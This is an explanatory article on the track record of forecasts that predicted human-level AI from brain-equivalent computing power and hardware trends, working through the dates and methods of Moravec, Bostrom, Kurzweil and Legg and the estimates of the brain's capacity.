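# Track record of early predictions of human-level AI from computing power

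## How a forecast from brain capacity and hardware trends works

Human-level AI is AI that does intellectual work about as well as people do. Since the 1970s, and mostly in the 1990s and 2000s, a few writers have tried to predict when it will arrive by looking at computer hardware. They estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does, then projected the growth of computing power to find when it would reach that number. The best known are the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), calls the method compute-centric forecasting and traces it back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1970 combined an estimate of the brain's size with the trend towards smaller components.

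A judgment-based forecast is a date or probability that an expert gives from overall impression, without an explicit model. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists surveys of AI researchers, which collect forecasts of this kind, alongside Kurzweil's extrapolation. Calculating a date from brain capacity and hardware trends is worthwhile only if it produced more accurate dates than informed people reached without it.

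### The formula and its units

A compute-centric forecast starts from brain-equivalent compute, C, in operations per second. The forecaster then picks a machine and writes down its capacity c0 in the starting year t0. That capacity is a budget multiplied by price-performance, the operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. With a doubling time D for the machine's capacity, the hardware date is

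t = t0 + D × log2(C / c0)

The logarithm is the number of doublings in speed needed. A machine eight times too slow needs three doublings, and one a thousand times too slow needs about ten. The forecast then adds the software lag L, the time between the hardware date t and a working human-level AI, to give an arrival date of t + L.

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) treats the hardware part more generally, defining the date as when price-performance multiplied by a project's budget first reaches C. The formula above is the special case where price-performance grows exponentially at a steady rate and the budget is fixed. But budgets change. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, while the computation used to train leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. Developers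 made up the difference largely by buying more chips and running them for longer.

Writers use different units. Moravec counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Bostrom used "ops". Later writers mostly prefer FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine does each second. Converting instructions to FLOP hardly affects the dates. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, used a relationship fitted to past computers and got about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s for Moravec's figure, which is lower by a factor of about three, or less than two doublings.

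### Moore's law and the doubling time

The forecasters used Moore's law for D, but the law has been stated with different doubling times. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that the number of components on a chip, at the size where each component costs least, had been doubling about every year. He expected 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page. The popular figure of 18 months came from a rough calculation by Dave House of Intel, and Moore denied ever having given it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) reported.

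Forecasters used three doubling times for computer capacity, which imply growth over a decade of about 32-fold (24 months), 100-fold (18 months) or 1,000-fold (12 months). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) thought, based on his data, that capacity had doubled every 24 months after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

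Moore counted components on a chip, but a forecaster of AI needs a measure of computing speed, preferably speed per dollar. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) noted this shift in meaning and proposed using "Moore's law" for exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Density and speed had risen together until then, so the choice had made little practical difference. He also thought the law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, which is a reason for caution about his later dates.

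### Bostrom's example, worked through

The formula is easiest to follow in Bostrom's paper, which gives nearly all of its inputs. He started with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He used two estimates of the brain's capacity: 10^14 operations per second, which Moravec had scaled up from the retina, and 10^17, which came from a count of neurons and synapses. He used doubling times of 12 and 18 months for computing power.

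The lower target, 10^14, is 67 times the 1997 machine's capacity of 1.5 × 10^12, or 6.1 doublings. Hardware would reach it at the start of 2004 if capacity doubled every year, or after 9.1 years, at the start of 2007, if it doubled every 18 months. The higher target is 67,000 times the 1997 machine's capacity, or 16 doublings.

| Target (operations per second) | Doublings | 12 months: computed | 12 months: printed | 18 months: computed | 18 months: printed |
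|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004.0 | 2004 | 2007.0 | 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014.0 | 2015 | 2022.0 | 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015.3 | 2015 | 2024.0 | 2024 |

Bostrom's printed dates for the higher target are one and two years later than the formula gives, probably because he rounded the target in the text but used the unrounded figure in his calculation. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5 × 10^3 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives 2.5 × 10^17, but he wrote 10^17. With the unrounded figure, the formula returns exactly his dates of 2015 and 2024 (last row of the table). The same four dates already appear in version 1.1 of the paper (Bostrom 1997), so no later revision caused the gap. The discrepancy is trivial, and the method reproduces his results well.

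These dates are for the world's best supercomputer. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years, depending on funding, before researchers working on general AI could use a machine of that capacity.

### Which machine to count

That ten-year allowance is as long as some of the extrapolations. It depends on whose computer the forecaster has in mind, and nothing in neuroscience or chip-making determines it. The next table keeps the brain's capacity at Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS and changes only the computer. The first row uses Bostrom's supercomputer, and the other two use Moravec's figures for the power available to an individual AI or robotics program in 1998 and for an ordinary personal computer in 1997.

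| Machine | Capacity | Doublings needed | D = 12 months | D = 18 months | D = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record supercomputer | 1.5 million MIPS | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| AI laboratory's machine | 500 MIPS | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| Personal computer | 100 MIPS | 19.9 | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |

If computing power doubles every 18 months, personal computers trail supercomputers by twenty years. Moravec based his forecast on personal computers. He granted that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough, but he could not see why anybody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. He argued that human-like machines would make economic sense once the hardware for their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

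Two critics questioned Moravec's focus on cheap machines. One of them, Hanson (1998), asked in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* whether the pace of AI depends on the median researcher's computer or the largest one that any researcher can get. If it depends on the median, a funder could speed up the field by sacking most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a toy model in which a 100-MIPS workstation costs $100,000 a year to run and the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with workstations would each have 100 million MIPS in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million machines would have that power by year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. He therefore preferred the cheap machine partly because he thought that developing the software would take experiments by many people,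 who would all need the hardware.

Grace objected to Moravec's price threshold of $1,000. She expected somebody to build a human-level AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, since a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid around $50 an hour is worth roughly that much. Moravec's $1,000 brain, running for a few years at 40 hours a week, would cost about 16 cents an hour. Raising the threshold to $1 million makes the predicted date a bit over a decade earlier. Grace's threshold seems better for predicting the first human-level AI, which needs only one buyer, while Moravec's suits predicting when robots will be cheap enough for everyone.

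### How far an error moves the date

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously, but these differences have a limited effect on the forecast date because the forecast assumes that computing power keeps doubling. A thousandfold error in C is about ten doublings, which is 10 years at a 12-month doubling time and 15 at 18 months. Bostrom pointed out that a further factor of ten would add only three to five years to his upper dates. Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's article in 1998, complained that MIPS ratings depend heavily on the benchmark and the type of processor, but he didn't pursue the objection because the estimates were good only to an order of magnitude anyway.

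The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time, because an error in it repeats with every doubling. Each extra month in D delays the hardware date by 20 months for the personal computer in the table above and by six months for the supercomputer. This sensitivity affected Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report on brain emulation for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They projected when $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s, which they estimated was enough to simulate a network of spiking neurons. Commodity computer prices gave 2042 and supercomputer trends gave 2019, a gap of 23 years. The two trends were already 15 years apart at 10^15 FLOP/s, which they dated to 2023 and 2008. The other eight years come from the slower growth of the commodity trend over the remaining factor of a thousand.

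The speed of the starting machine can also affect the forecast date more than the growth rate does. In a later essay, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom assumed a slower doubling time of two years but still forecast that supercomputers would reach his upper estimate of the brain's capacity before 2019. His earlier forecast, which used a doubling time of 18 months, was 2024. Starting from 10^15 operations per second in 2005, the speed he had expected of IBM's planned Blue Gene machine, would produce the date before 2019.

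An accurate hardware date is weak evidence that the forecaster understood the brain. With an 18-month doubling time, a brain estimate that is ten times too high or too low shifts the date by only about five years.

### The software lag and the cost of training

L is the least developed part of the method. Grace described the two extremes. If the brain relies on simple algorithms, human-level AI might follow almost as soon as somebody has the hardware and tries a few brain-like programs. If the brain relies on major algorithms that nobody has discovered, having enough hardware to match it is nearly irrelevant.

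Adding L to the hardware date can also mislead, because people work on software while the hardware is still improving. Sandberg's 2014 model of brain emulation takes the latest of three dates, for hardware, for brain scanning and for the neuroscience needed to interpret the scans. Hardware came last in 56% of 100,000 simulated scenarios and neuroscience in 35%, though Sandberg warned that the inputs were largely his own guesses. Bostrom's paper has the same structure. He made "a wild guess" that neuroscience would need fifteen years, until about 2012, to learn enough of the brain's basic principles to put them into a computer. That is four to eight years after his lower hardware dates of 2004 to 2008. There is no lag if the hardware arrives between 2015 and 2024, because the neuroscience would already be done.

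The classic forecasts compared the brain with running compute, the operations per second that a trained AI system uses when it works. But a modern system first has to acquire its abilities in training, by adjusting itself over a huge number of examples. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, objected that a developer must also be able to afford the training, which involves running the system a great many times. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned from about 5 million games.

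*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses the standard approximations for language models. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or fragment of text. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s to run at ten tokens a second. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which would occupy a machine of that speed for about 19,000 years.

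Carlsmith built on the objection by pointing out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write directly, so estimating training compute begins to put a number on part of L. Moravec had half of this idea in 1998, when he expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in the robot, to do the learning once and copy the results into every machine. At that ratio training causes no delay, since a factory can spend $1 million in the year when a robot's brain costs $1,000. But training the language model above in three months would take about 76,000 times the computing power needed to run it.

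## What was predicted, and how the dates moved

Most of the forecasters gave one date for the hardware and another for AI itself, and later readers have often mistaken the hardware date for the AI date. Moravec's forecasts are the easiest to follow over time. He published new ones from 1976 until 2004 and twice described how his expectations had changed, though those descriptions don't fully match the forecasts he had published.

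### Moravec's ten-year forecast

In the 1970s Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford's AI laboratory, was programming a vehicle to steer around obstacles using a television camera. His program needed several minutes to process each picture. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought the computers were hopelessly slow. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the brain was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. A PDP-10 ran at about one million instructions per second, so his estimate for the brain was roughly 10^12 instructions per second.

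He then worked out when that much power would be affordable. For $1,000, a bulk buyer could get a small processor and some memory, enough for a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. A million dollars would buy a thousand of these machines, but matching a brain would take a million of them. The price of a transistor had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected it to fall faster because manufacturers were about to put microprocessors into washing machines, televisions and cars. He assumed it would fall 100-fold in the first five years and tenfold in the next five, so that a million dollars would buy the power of a brain by about 1986. At the earlier rate, it would have taken until 1991.

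Two years later, Moravec (1978) repeated the calculation in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* and added a date for AI. The science fiction magazine *Analog* bought a version of this essay. He wrote that if the hardware arrived in ten years at the price of a medium-large computer, and software kept pace, machines that think as well as people would begin to appear in about 1988. Fifteen years later, they would cost as little as a pocket calculator. His one reason for optimism about software was that big computers make programming easier. He attached no probability to this conditional forecast.

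His later descriptions make the plan sound much more expensive. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, remembered calling for a "crash program" to spend billions of dollars on producing possibly one humanlike machine. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, compared it to the Apollo programme and put the cost at a few billion. But in 1978 he had put it at a million dollars. The likely explanation is that a million machines at $1,000 each would have cost a billion dollars if bought immediately, whereas the essay assumed that the buyer would wait for prices to fall. The difference affects how badly the forecast failed. If the forecast depended on an Apollo-scale project, it was never tested, because nobody paid for one, but if it said that a million dollars would be enough by 1988, it was wrong.

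### From a supercomputer to a personal computer

By the end of the 1970s it was clear that there would be no Apollo programme for AI. Moravec then expected a supercomputer with enough power in about twenty years, if people worked on it as hard as the weapons laboratories did on theirs. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that too. AI researchers were getting cheaper computers rather than faster ones. Their workstations cost tens of thousands of dollars, compared with a million for the same power in the 1970s, but still ran at only 1 MIPS.

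He therefore based his book *Mind Children* (1988) on personal computers. He also re-estimated the brain's computing power, this time from the retina, and raised the figure to ten trillion (10^13) operations per second. He wrote in the book that, if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would have this much power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. A review of the book by the technology site Street Tech gives the same price and year for the personal computer. His 1991 article *The Universal Robot* repeated the brain estimate and equated it with ten thousand Cray 2 machines, then among the world's leading supercomputers.

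In his 1998 preface, Moravec recalled the machine predicted in *Mind Children* as a $10,000 personal computer due in forty years, not a $1,000 one. In 2004 he dated the $10,000 machine to "about 2020 or 2030". In the book, the price falls 10,000-fold, from $10 million in 2010 to $1,000 in 2030, which is a halving every 18 months. On that trend, a $10,000 machine would have arrived in about 2025, about five years before the $1,000 one.

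The hardware date had moved from 1988 to 2030, and the same trend can be used to divide the 42-year delay into three parts. In 1978 Moravec expected a million dollars to buy 10^12 operations per second by 1988, but *Mind Children* implied that it would not do so until about 2010, which accounts for 22 years. The tenfold higher estimate of the brain's capacity added five years, and waiting for a $1,000 machine instead of a million-dollar one added fifteen.

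More than half the delay in Moravec's predicted date came from misjudging the price of computers, which looks like the most reliable part of the method. Much of this error was in the starting price. In the 1970s he had assumed that $1,000 bought a machine almost as fast as a PDP-10, but he was pricing bare components bought in quantity, not a complete computer that a researcher could use. In his 1998 paper he wrote that 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in 1990, in a low-end personal computer.

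*Mind Children* also contains a forecast for AI itself. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted its opening, in which Moravec wrote that he believed robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. According to the book description on the Social Science Research Council's *Mind Children* page, machines would achieve human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028. The two dates are compatible, because robots could reach human intelligence before they became common.

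### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of AI, thinks Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) uses an invented dialogue to criticise forecasts that start from the brain. In it, a character called Hans Moravec announces in 1988 that his new book projects "strong AI" (human-level AI) for "2010 or thereabouts".

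Several readers disputed this in the comments. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed to Moravec's 1998 paper, where the dates are for the arrival of cheap hardware. Gwern took the paper to mean that serious research could start only once that hardware was available, and found no commitment about how long the research would take. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have updated his argument by 1998, after seeing ten more years pass, which made the 1988 book the relevant text.

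Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky had probably misread the book. The only source he could find for the 2010 date was the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer. From the surrounding text, he thought Moravec expected transformative effects from AI sometime between 2010 and 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found predictions of a personal computer with the power of the brain in forty years and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty, but nothing more precise or earlier. He also repeated another commenter's claim that a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years" was about intelligent machines and not just hardware, but the predicted date would still be 2028.

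Christiano and Kokotajlo are right that Moravec did not predict human-level AI for 2010. The sentence that mentions 2010 is about what a supercomputer would cost if a trend continued, and the book opens with a different date for intelligent robots. Moravec had also switched to personal computers because he no longer expected AI researchers to get supercomputers. In 2004 he noted that several machines could already do more than ten trillion operations per second, including one Virginia Tech had built from Macintosh computers for about $6 million. He didn't treat the absence of human-level AI as surprising, and remarked only that the supercomputers were not available for robotics.

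*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* presents AI by 2010 as Moravec's own projection, but that date is an inference from what he wrote. Yudkowsky's reading has some support, because Moravec described ten trillion operations per second as what a humanlike computer required, and in that sentence he made no allowance for software. A reader who believes that hardware is the only obstacle, and that somebody will pay $10 million, would conclude that AI arrives by 2010. Moravec's 1978 essay is a better example of an overconfident forecast.

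### Moravec's forecasts after 1988

Moravec's date for the $1,000 computer hardly changed after *Mind Children*. In 1998 he expected 100 million MIPS "in home computers before 2030", and in 2004 he still said about 2030. Meanwhile he had raised his estimate of the brain tenfold, to 10^14 instructions per second, because he now scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. That should have delayed the date by several years, but newer data had convinced him that computing was getting cheaper faster than before, and the two changes roughly cancelled.

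His date for AI did move. In the 1995 article *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he expected robots to surpass people "in about fifty years", or around 2045, after four generations of robots lasting about a decade each. In the preface of May 1998, he gave the four generations the minds of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human, and projected humanlike competence in $1,000 computers in forty years, or 2038. In the paper from the same period, he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social interaction among the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2050, though that date is for the last human skills to be matched.

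Moravec's 1999 article for general readers, *Rise of the Robots*, gives two dates. In the text, he predicted a freely moving machine with a human being's intellectual capabilities by 2040, but the line under the title gives 2050. The article is also inconsistent about hardware. Moravec reported that computing power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, but said that "at the present pace" it would take 30 or 40 years to make a personal computer a million times as powerful. A millionfold increase is twenty doublings, which would take only 20 years at that pace. His estimate fits the doubling times of 18 to 24 months from the decades before. By December 2000, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he had lowered the estimate to two or three decades.

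In 1988, Moravec predicted human-level AI between 2028 and 2038. By the end of the 1990s, his dates ranged from 2038 to 2050, still about forty or fifty years away, but his date for the necessary hardware had not changed. The software lag implied by his forecasts therefore grew from less than ten years to between ten and twenty, though he never estimated it separately.

Moravec never stated a probability. He came closest in the 1998 preface, where he wrote that his schedule was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run, which he considered typical of technological forecasts. He expected to correct it in another book, "dated, say, 2008!" For the short run, he predicted factory vehicles that could navigate unmapped areas on their own by about 2000, small robot vacuum cleaners for the home by 2005, and multipurpose robots by 2010.

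### Vinge and others who used the hardware trend loosely

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, for which he cited Moravec, but he did not calculate the dates from that trend, set a threshold of computing power or name a class of machine. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain. The essay popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which such an intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee.

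Ray Solomonoff, who had helped found the field of AI in the 1950s, used computing trends to model what would happen after machines matched people. His 1985 paper *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* is best known for this model, which gives no date for human-level AI itself. If human-level machines took four years to double their own speed, the next doubling would take two years and the one after that a year, with speed growing without limit as the machines neared what he called the "infinity point".

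Hugo de Garis relied much more on hardware. In the 1990s he led a project in Japan to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. He later extrapolated Moore's law to predict that computers would store one bit per atom around 2020, and argued that machines far more intelligent than humans would follow this century.

Around 2001 the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, guessed that its own AI would exceed human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The guess depended on the institute's research plan and funding, not on an estimate of the brain's computing power. It is much closer to a prediction of human-level AI in 2010 than anything Moravec wrote in *Mind Children*.

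### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's best-known dates refer to different events. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. By 2029, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. He made a public bet on the 2029 date and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he also predicted that the singularity would come in 2045.

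The 2045 date comes from comparing the world's new computers with all human brains, a calculation that AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructed from the book. Kurzweil put the capacity of all human brains at 10^26 calculations per second, which is 10^16 for each of ten billion people. He expected that by the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would add at least 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all human brains. Kurzweil did not think this would change human intelligence profoundly enough to count as the singularity. He calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, so the computers produced in one year would have a billion times the capacity of all human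 brains, and he chose that as the threshold.

AI Impacts pointed out that Kurzweil meant to compare all the machine computation in the world with all the biological computation, but counted only the machines produced in a single year instead of all those in operation. If production doubles every year, last year's machines add half as much capacity as this year's, those from the year before add a quarter, and so on, so the total is never more than twice one year's production. Correcting the mistake would therefore make his predicted date for the singularity at most a year earlier. AI Impacts also thought the two quantities would be similar in practice if hardware lasts only a few years.

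The choice of a billion matters more, and AI Impacts saw no reason why the disruption would require that much computing power. At the growth rate Kurzweil assumed, a threshold of a thousand times human capacity instead of a billion would have given a date about nine years earlier. That growth rate is also surprisingly high. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 takes thirty doublings, and he allowed about fourteen years for them, so price-performance would have to double every five or six months. If it doubled once a year, as Moravec thought it did in the late 1990s, the billion-fold threshold would be reached in about 2062. Kurzweil got 2045 because he believed the growth rate was itself increasing.

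Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is the one to compare with Moravec's dates for AI. AI Impacts found that it seemed to rest on the same hardware projections and a claim about software. Kurzweil wrote that enough hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and that people would also have to understand how the brain works. He thought this understanding was growing exponentially. According to AI Impacts, he never converted this rate into years or compared it with hardware progress. His 1999 version puts about nine years between the $1,000 brain and the Turing test, but he did not derive that gap from anything.

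### Bostrom's case for superintelligence

Bostrom's hardware dates were 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate of the brain's capacity and 2015 to 2024 for the higher one. He went further in his abstract, promising to outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the century, or by 2033. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He expected it to follow soon after human-level AI, because AI systems would help to design better ones and their hardware would keep getting faster.

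In a postscript to the paper from October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, above the lower estimate, and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In another, from March 2008, he wrote that he had deliberately chosen the word "case" in the abstract, since one could also make a case against. He put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

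So in 2008, Bostrom did not think superintelligence was more likely than not by 2033. It is harder to know what he would have said in 1998. He gave a probability only after the first of his hardware dates had passed without any sign of human-level AI, and most readers of the original abstract would have thought he was more confident. He gave no probability for human-level AI, which he would have had to consider at least slightly more likely than superintelligence by the same date.

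### Legg's probability distribution

Legg was the only one of these forecasters to publish a probability distribution. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), a blog post from the end of December, he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. When he tried to be more systematic, the most likely year (the mode) was still about 2025, but the mean was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

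Legg's date of 2025 depended less directly on hardware than Moravec's or Kurzweil's dates did, and was closer to a judgment informed by a careful look at hardware trends than to a calculation from them. He plotted the speeds of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, as measured by LINPACK, a standard test of arithmetic speed. He projected 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, but didn't compare these numbers with the capacity of a brain to get a date. He concluded that computing power was no longer likely to be the obstacle and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms". More computing power would still help people search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones. He guessed that machine learning would produce something able to do the job of the brain's cortex within about ten years.

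In the comments under the post, the researcher Carl Shulman challenged the narrow range. He argued that other people with similar knowledge gave very different dates, so 90% confidence in an 18-year window required a good explanation of why they were wrong. He named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as an expert who strongly disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AI and hardware trends together, and that the few he had asked gave roughly the same estimates as his. He admitted there was quite likely a selection bias in whom he asked.

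Legg's 2009 post gave 2028 as the mean of his forecast for human-level AI. People often summarise this as a 50% chance by 2028, which is loose because the year with a 50% chance on either side is the median, and he did not give one. Two years later he described the same forecast as a log-normal distribution, which has a longer tail on the late side and a median between its mode and its mean. A log-normal curve that starts in 2010 and has Legg's mode and mean has its median in about 2027. Its narrowest 90% range runs from 2018 to about 2037, which matches the range he gave almost exactly.

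The one-year error is trivial, but the summary also leaves out how sure Legg was. His blog post implies a 90% chance of human-level AI by about 2036. In a 2011 interview, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. "50% by 2028" matches that interview exactly. The two forecasts have nearly the same median, but the 90% date in the interview is about fourteen years later than the one implied by the blog post.

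### The forecasts side by side

The table gives each forecast as its author originally stated it and labels later clarifications with their year. Where an author gave a number of years instead of a date, the date shown is that number added to the year of publication.

| Forecast | Brain-equivalent compute (operations per second) | Machine | Hardware date | Date for AI | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
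| Moravec, 1976 and 1978 | about 10^12 | $1 million of small processors | 1986 to 1988 | about 1988, if software kept pace | none |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer; $1,000 personal computer | before 2010; by 2030 | human equivalence by 2028; robots with human intelligence common by 2038 | none |
| Vinge, 1993 | none | none | none | superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | "surprised" by any other date |
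| Moravec, 1998 and 1999 | 10^14 | $1,000 home computer | before 2030 | 2038 to 2050 | "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008; 2015 to 2024 | a "case" for superintelligence by 2033 | under 50% by 2033 (added in 2008) |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer | about 2020 | Turing test by 2029 | no probability, but a public bet |
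| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 per person, 10^26 for humanity | $1,000 computer; one year's world production | early 2030s for production equal to humanity | Turing test by 2029; singularity in 2045 | none for 2045 |
| Legg, 2009 | none | fastest supercomputer | no longer the obstacle | mode 2025, mean 2028 | 90% between 2018 and 2036 |

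## Estimating the computing power of the brain

The forecasters estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. They could not measure it directly, because neurons do not execute instructions. Moravec took a small part of the nervous system whose work a program could imitate, counted the program's instructions and scaled up to the whole brain. Bostrom and Kurzweil multiplied the number of connections between neurons by the number of signals crossing each connection per second.

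### The retina method

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which processes the image before the optic nerve carries it to the brain. Biologists understood it well by the standards of nervous tissue, and robot vision programs already did similar work. In 1998 Moravec calculated as follows:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. That makes a million detections per image.
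2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, or 100 million for the whole image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

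Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate pictures. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) pointed out that Moravec knew people can detect flicker up to about 50 flashes a second. Using 50 would raise the estimate fivefold.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second works out to only 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His hardware estimate therefore depends on an optimistic assumption about software, that very efficient programs could reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does without modelling each one. Bostrom noted that if people can only learn to simplify these groups by first building a whole artificial brain, the savings in computing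 power will come too late for the first human-level AI.

Moravec also checked his figure of 100 million MIPS against the brain's memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so this matched his figure. But the match is at most weak support for it, because he assumed the one byte per synapse and thought computers kept to that ratio because it suited the pace at which people use them.

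### Why Moravec's figure rose a hundredfold

In the 1970s Moravec treated neurons as switches. He assumed the brain has 40 billion of them, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second. He put a PDP-10 at roughly 10^7 on the same measure, and used the resulting ratio of roughly a million to get his figure of 10^12. He also made an early version of the vision comparison, estimating that the human visual system was equivalent to about 100,000 PDP-10s.

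For *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec used the retina, and his estimate rose from 10^12 to 10^13. He wrote in 2004 that he had scaled up by the number of neurons, but this doesn't fit his other numbers. He gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would have produced 10^12 again, while 10^13 requires a ratio of 10,000. Carlsmith quotes the book as saying that retinal neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average, so Moravec was probably already compromising between the number of neurons and their volume. In the 1990s he switched fully to volume, which gave 10^14.

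The estimate depends heavily on the choice of ratio. Carlsmith collected several ratios, and the table applies each to Moravec's figure of 10^9 instructions per second for the retina.

| Basis for scaling | Brain divided by retina | Whole brain (instructions per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
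| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

Even the volume ratio is uncertain, because sources disagree about the size of the retina. Moravec later gave its weight as 0.02 grams, while the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated 0.4 grams. With Sarpeshkar's figure, scaling by volume gives 4 × 10^12, which is less than Moravec's 1988 estimate.

### Is the retina typical?

In the 1998 commentary where Hanson questioned Moravec's choice of machine, Anders Sandberg questioned Moravec's use of the retina. The retina is highly optimised for one job, fairly uniform in structure and flat, whereas the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. Sandberg preferred to scale by number of neurons. Assuming the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, this would make it 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina. He concluded that Moravec's 100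 million MIPS might be ten or a hundred times too small, but his ratios are smaller than Moravec's 100,000, so they imply that the estimate is ten to a hundred times too large.

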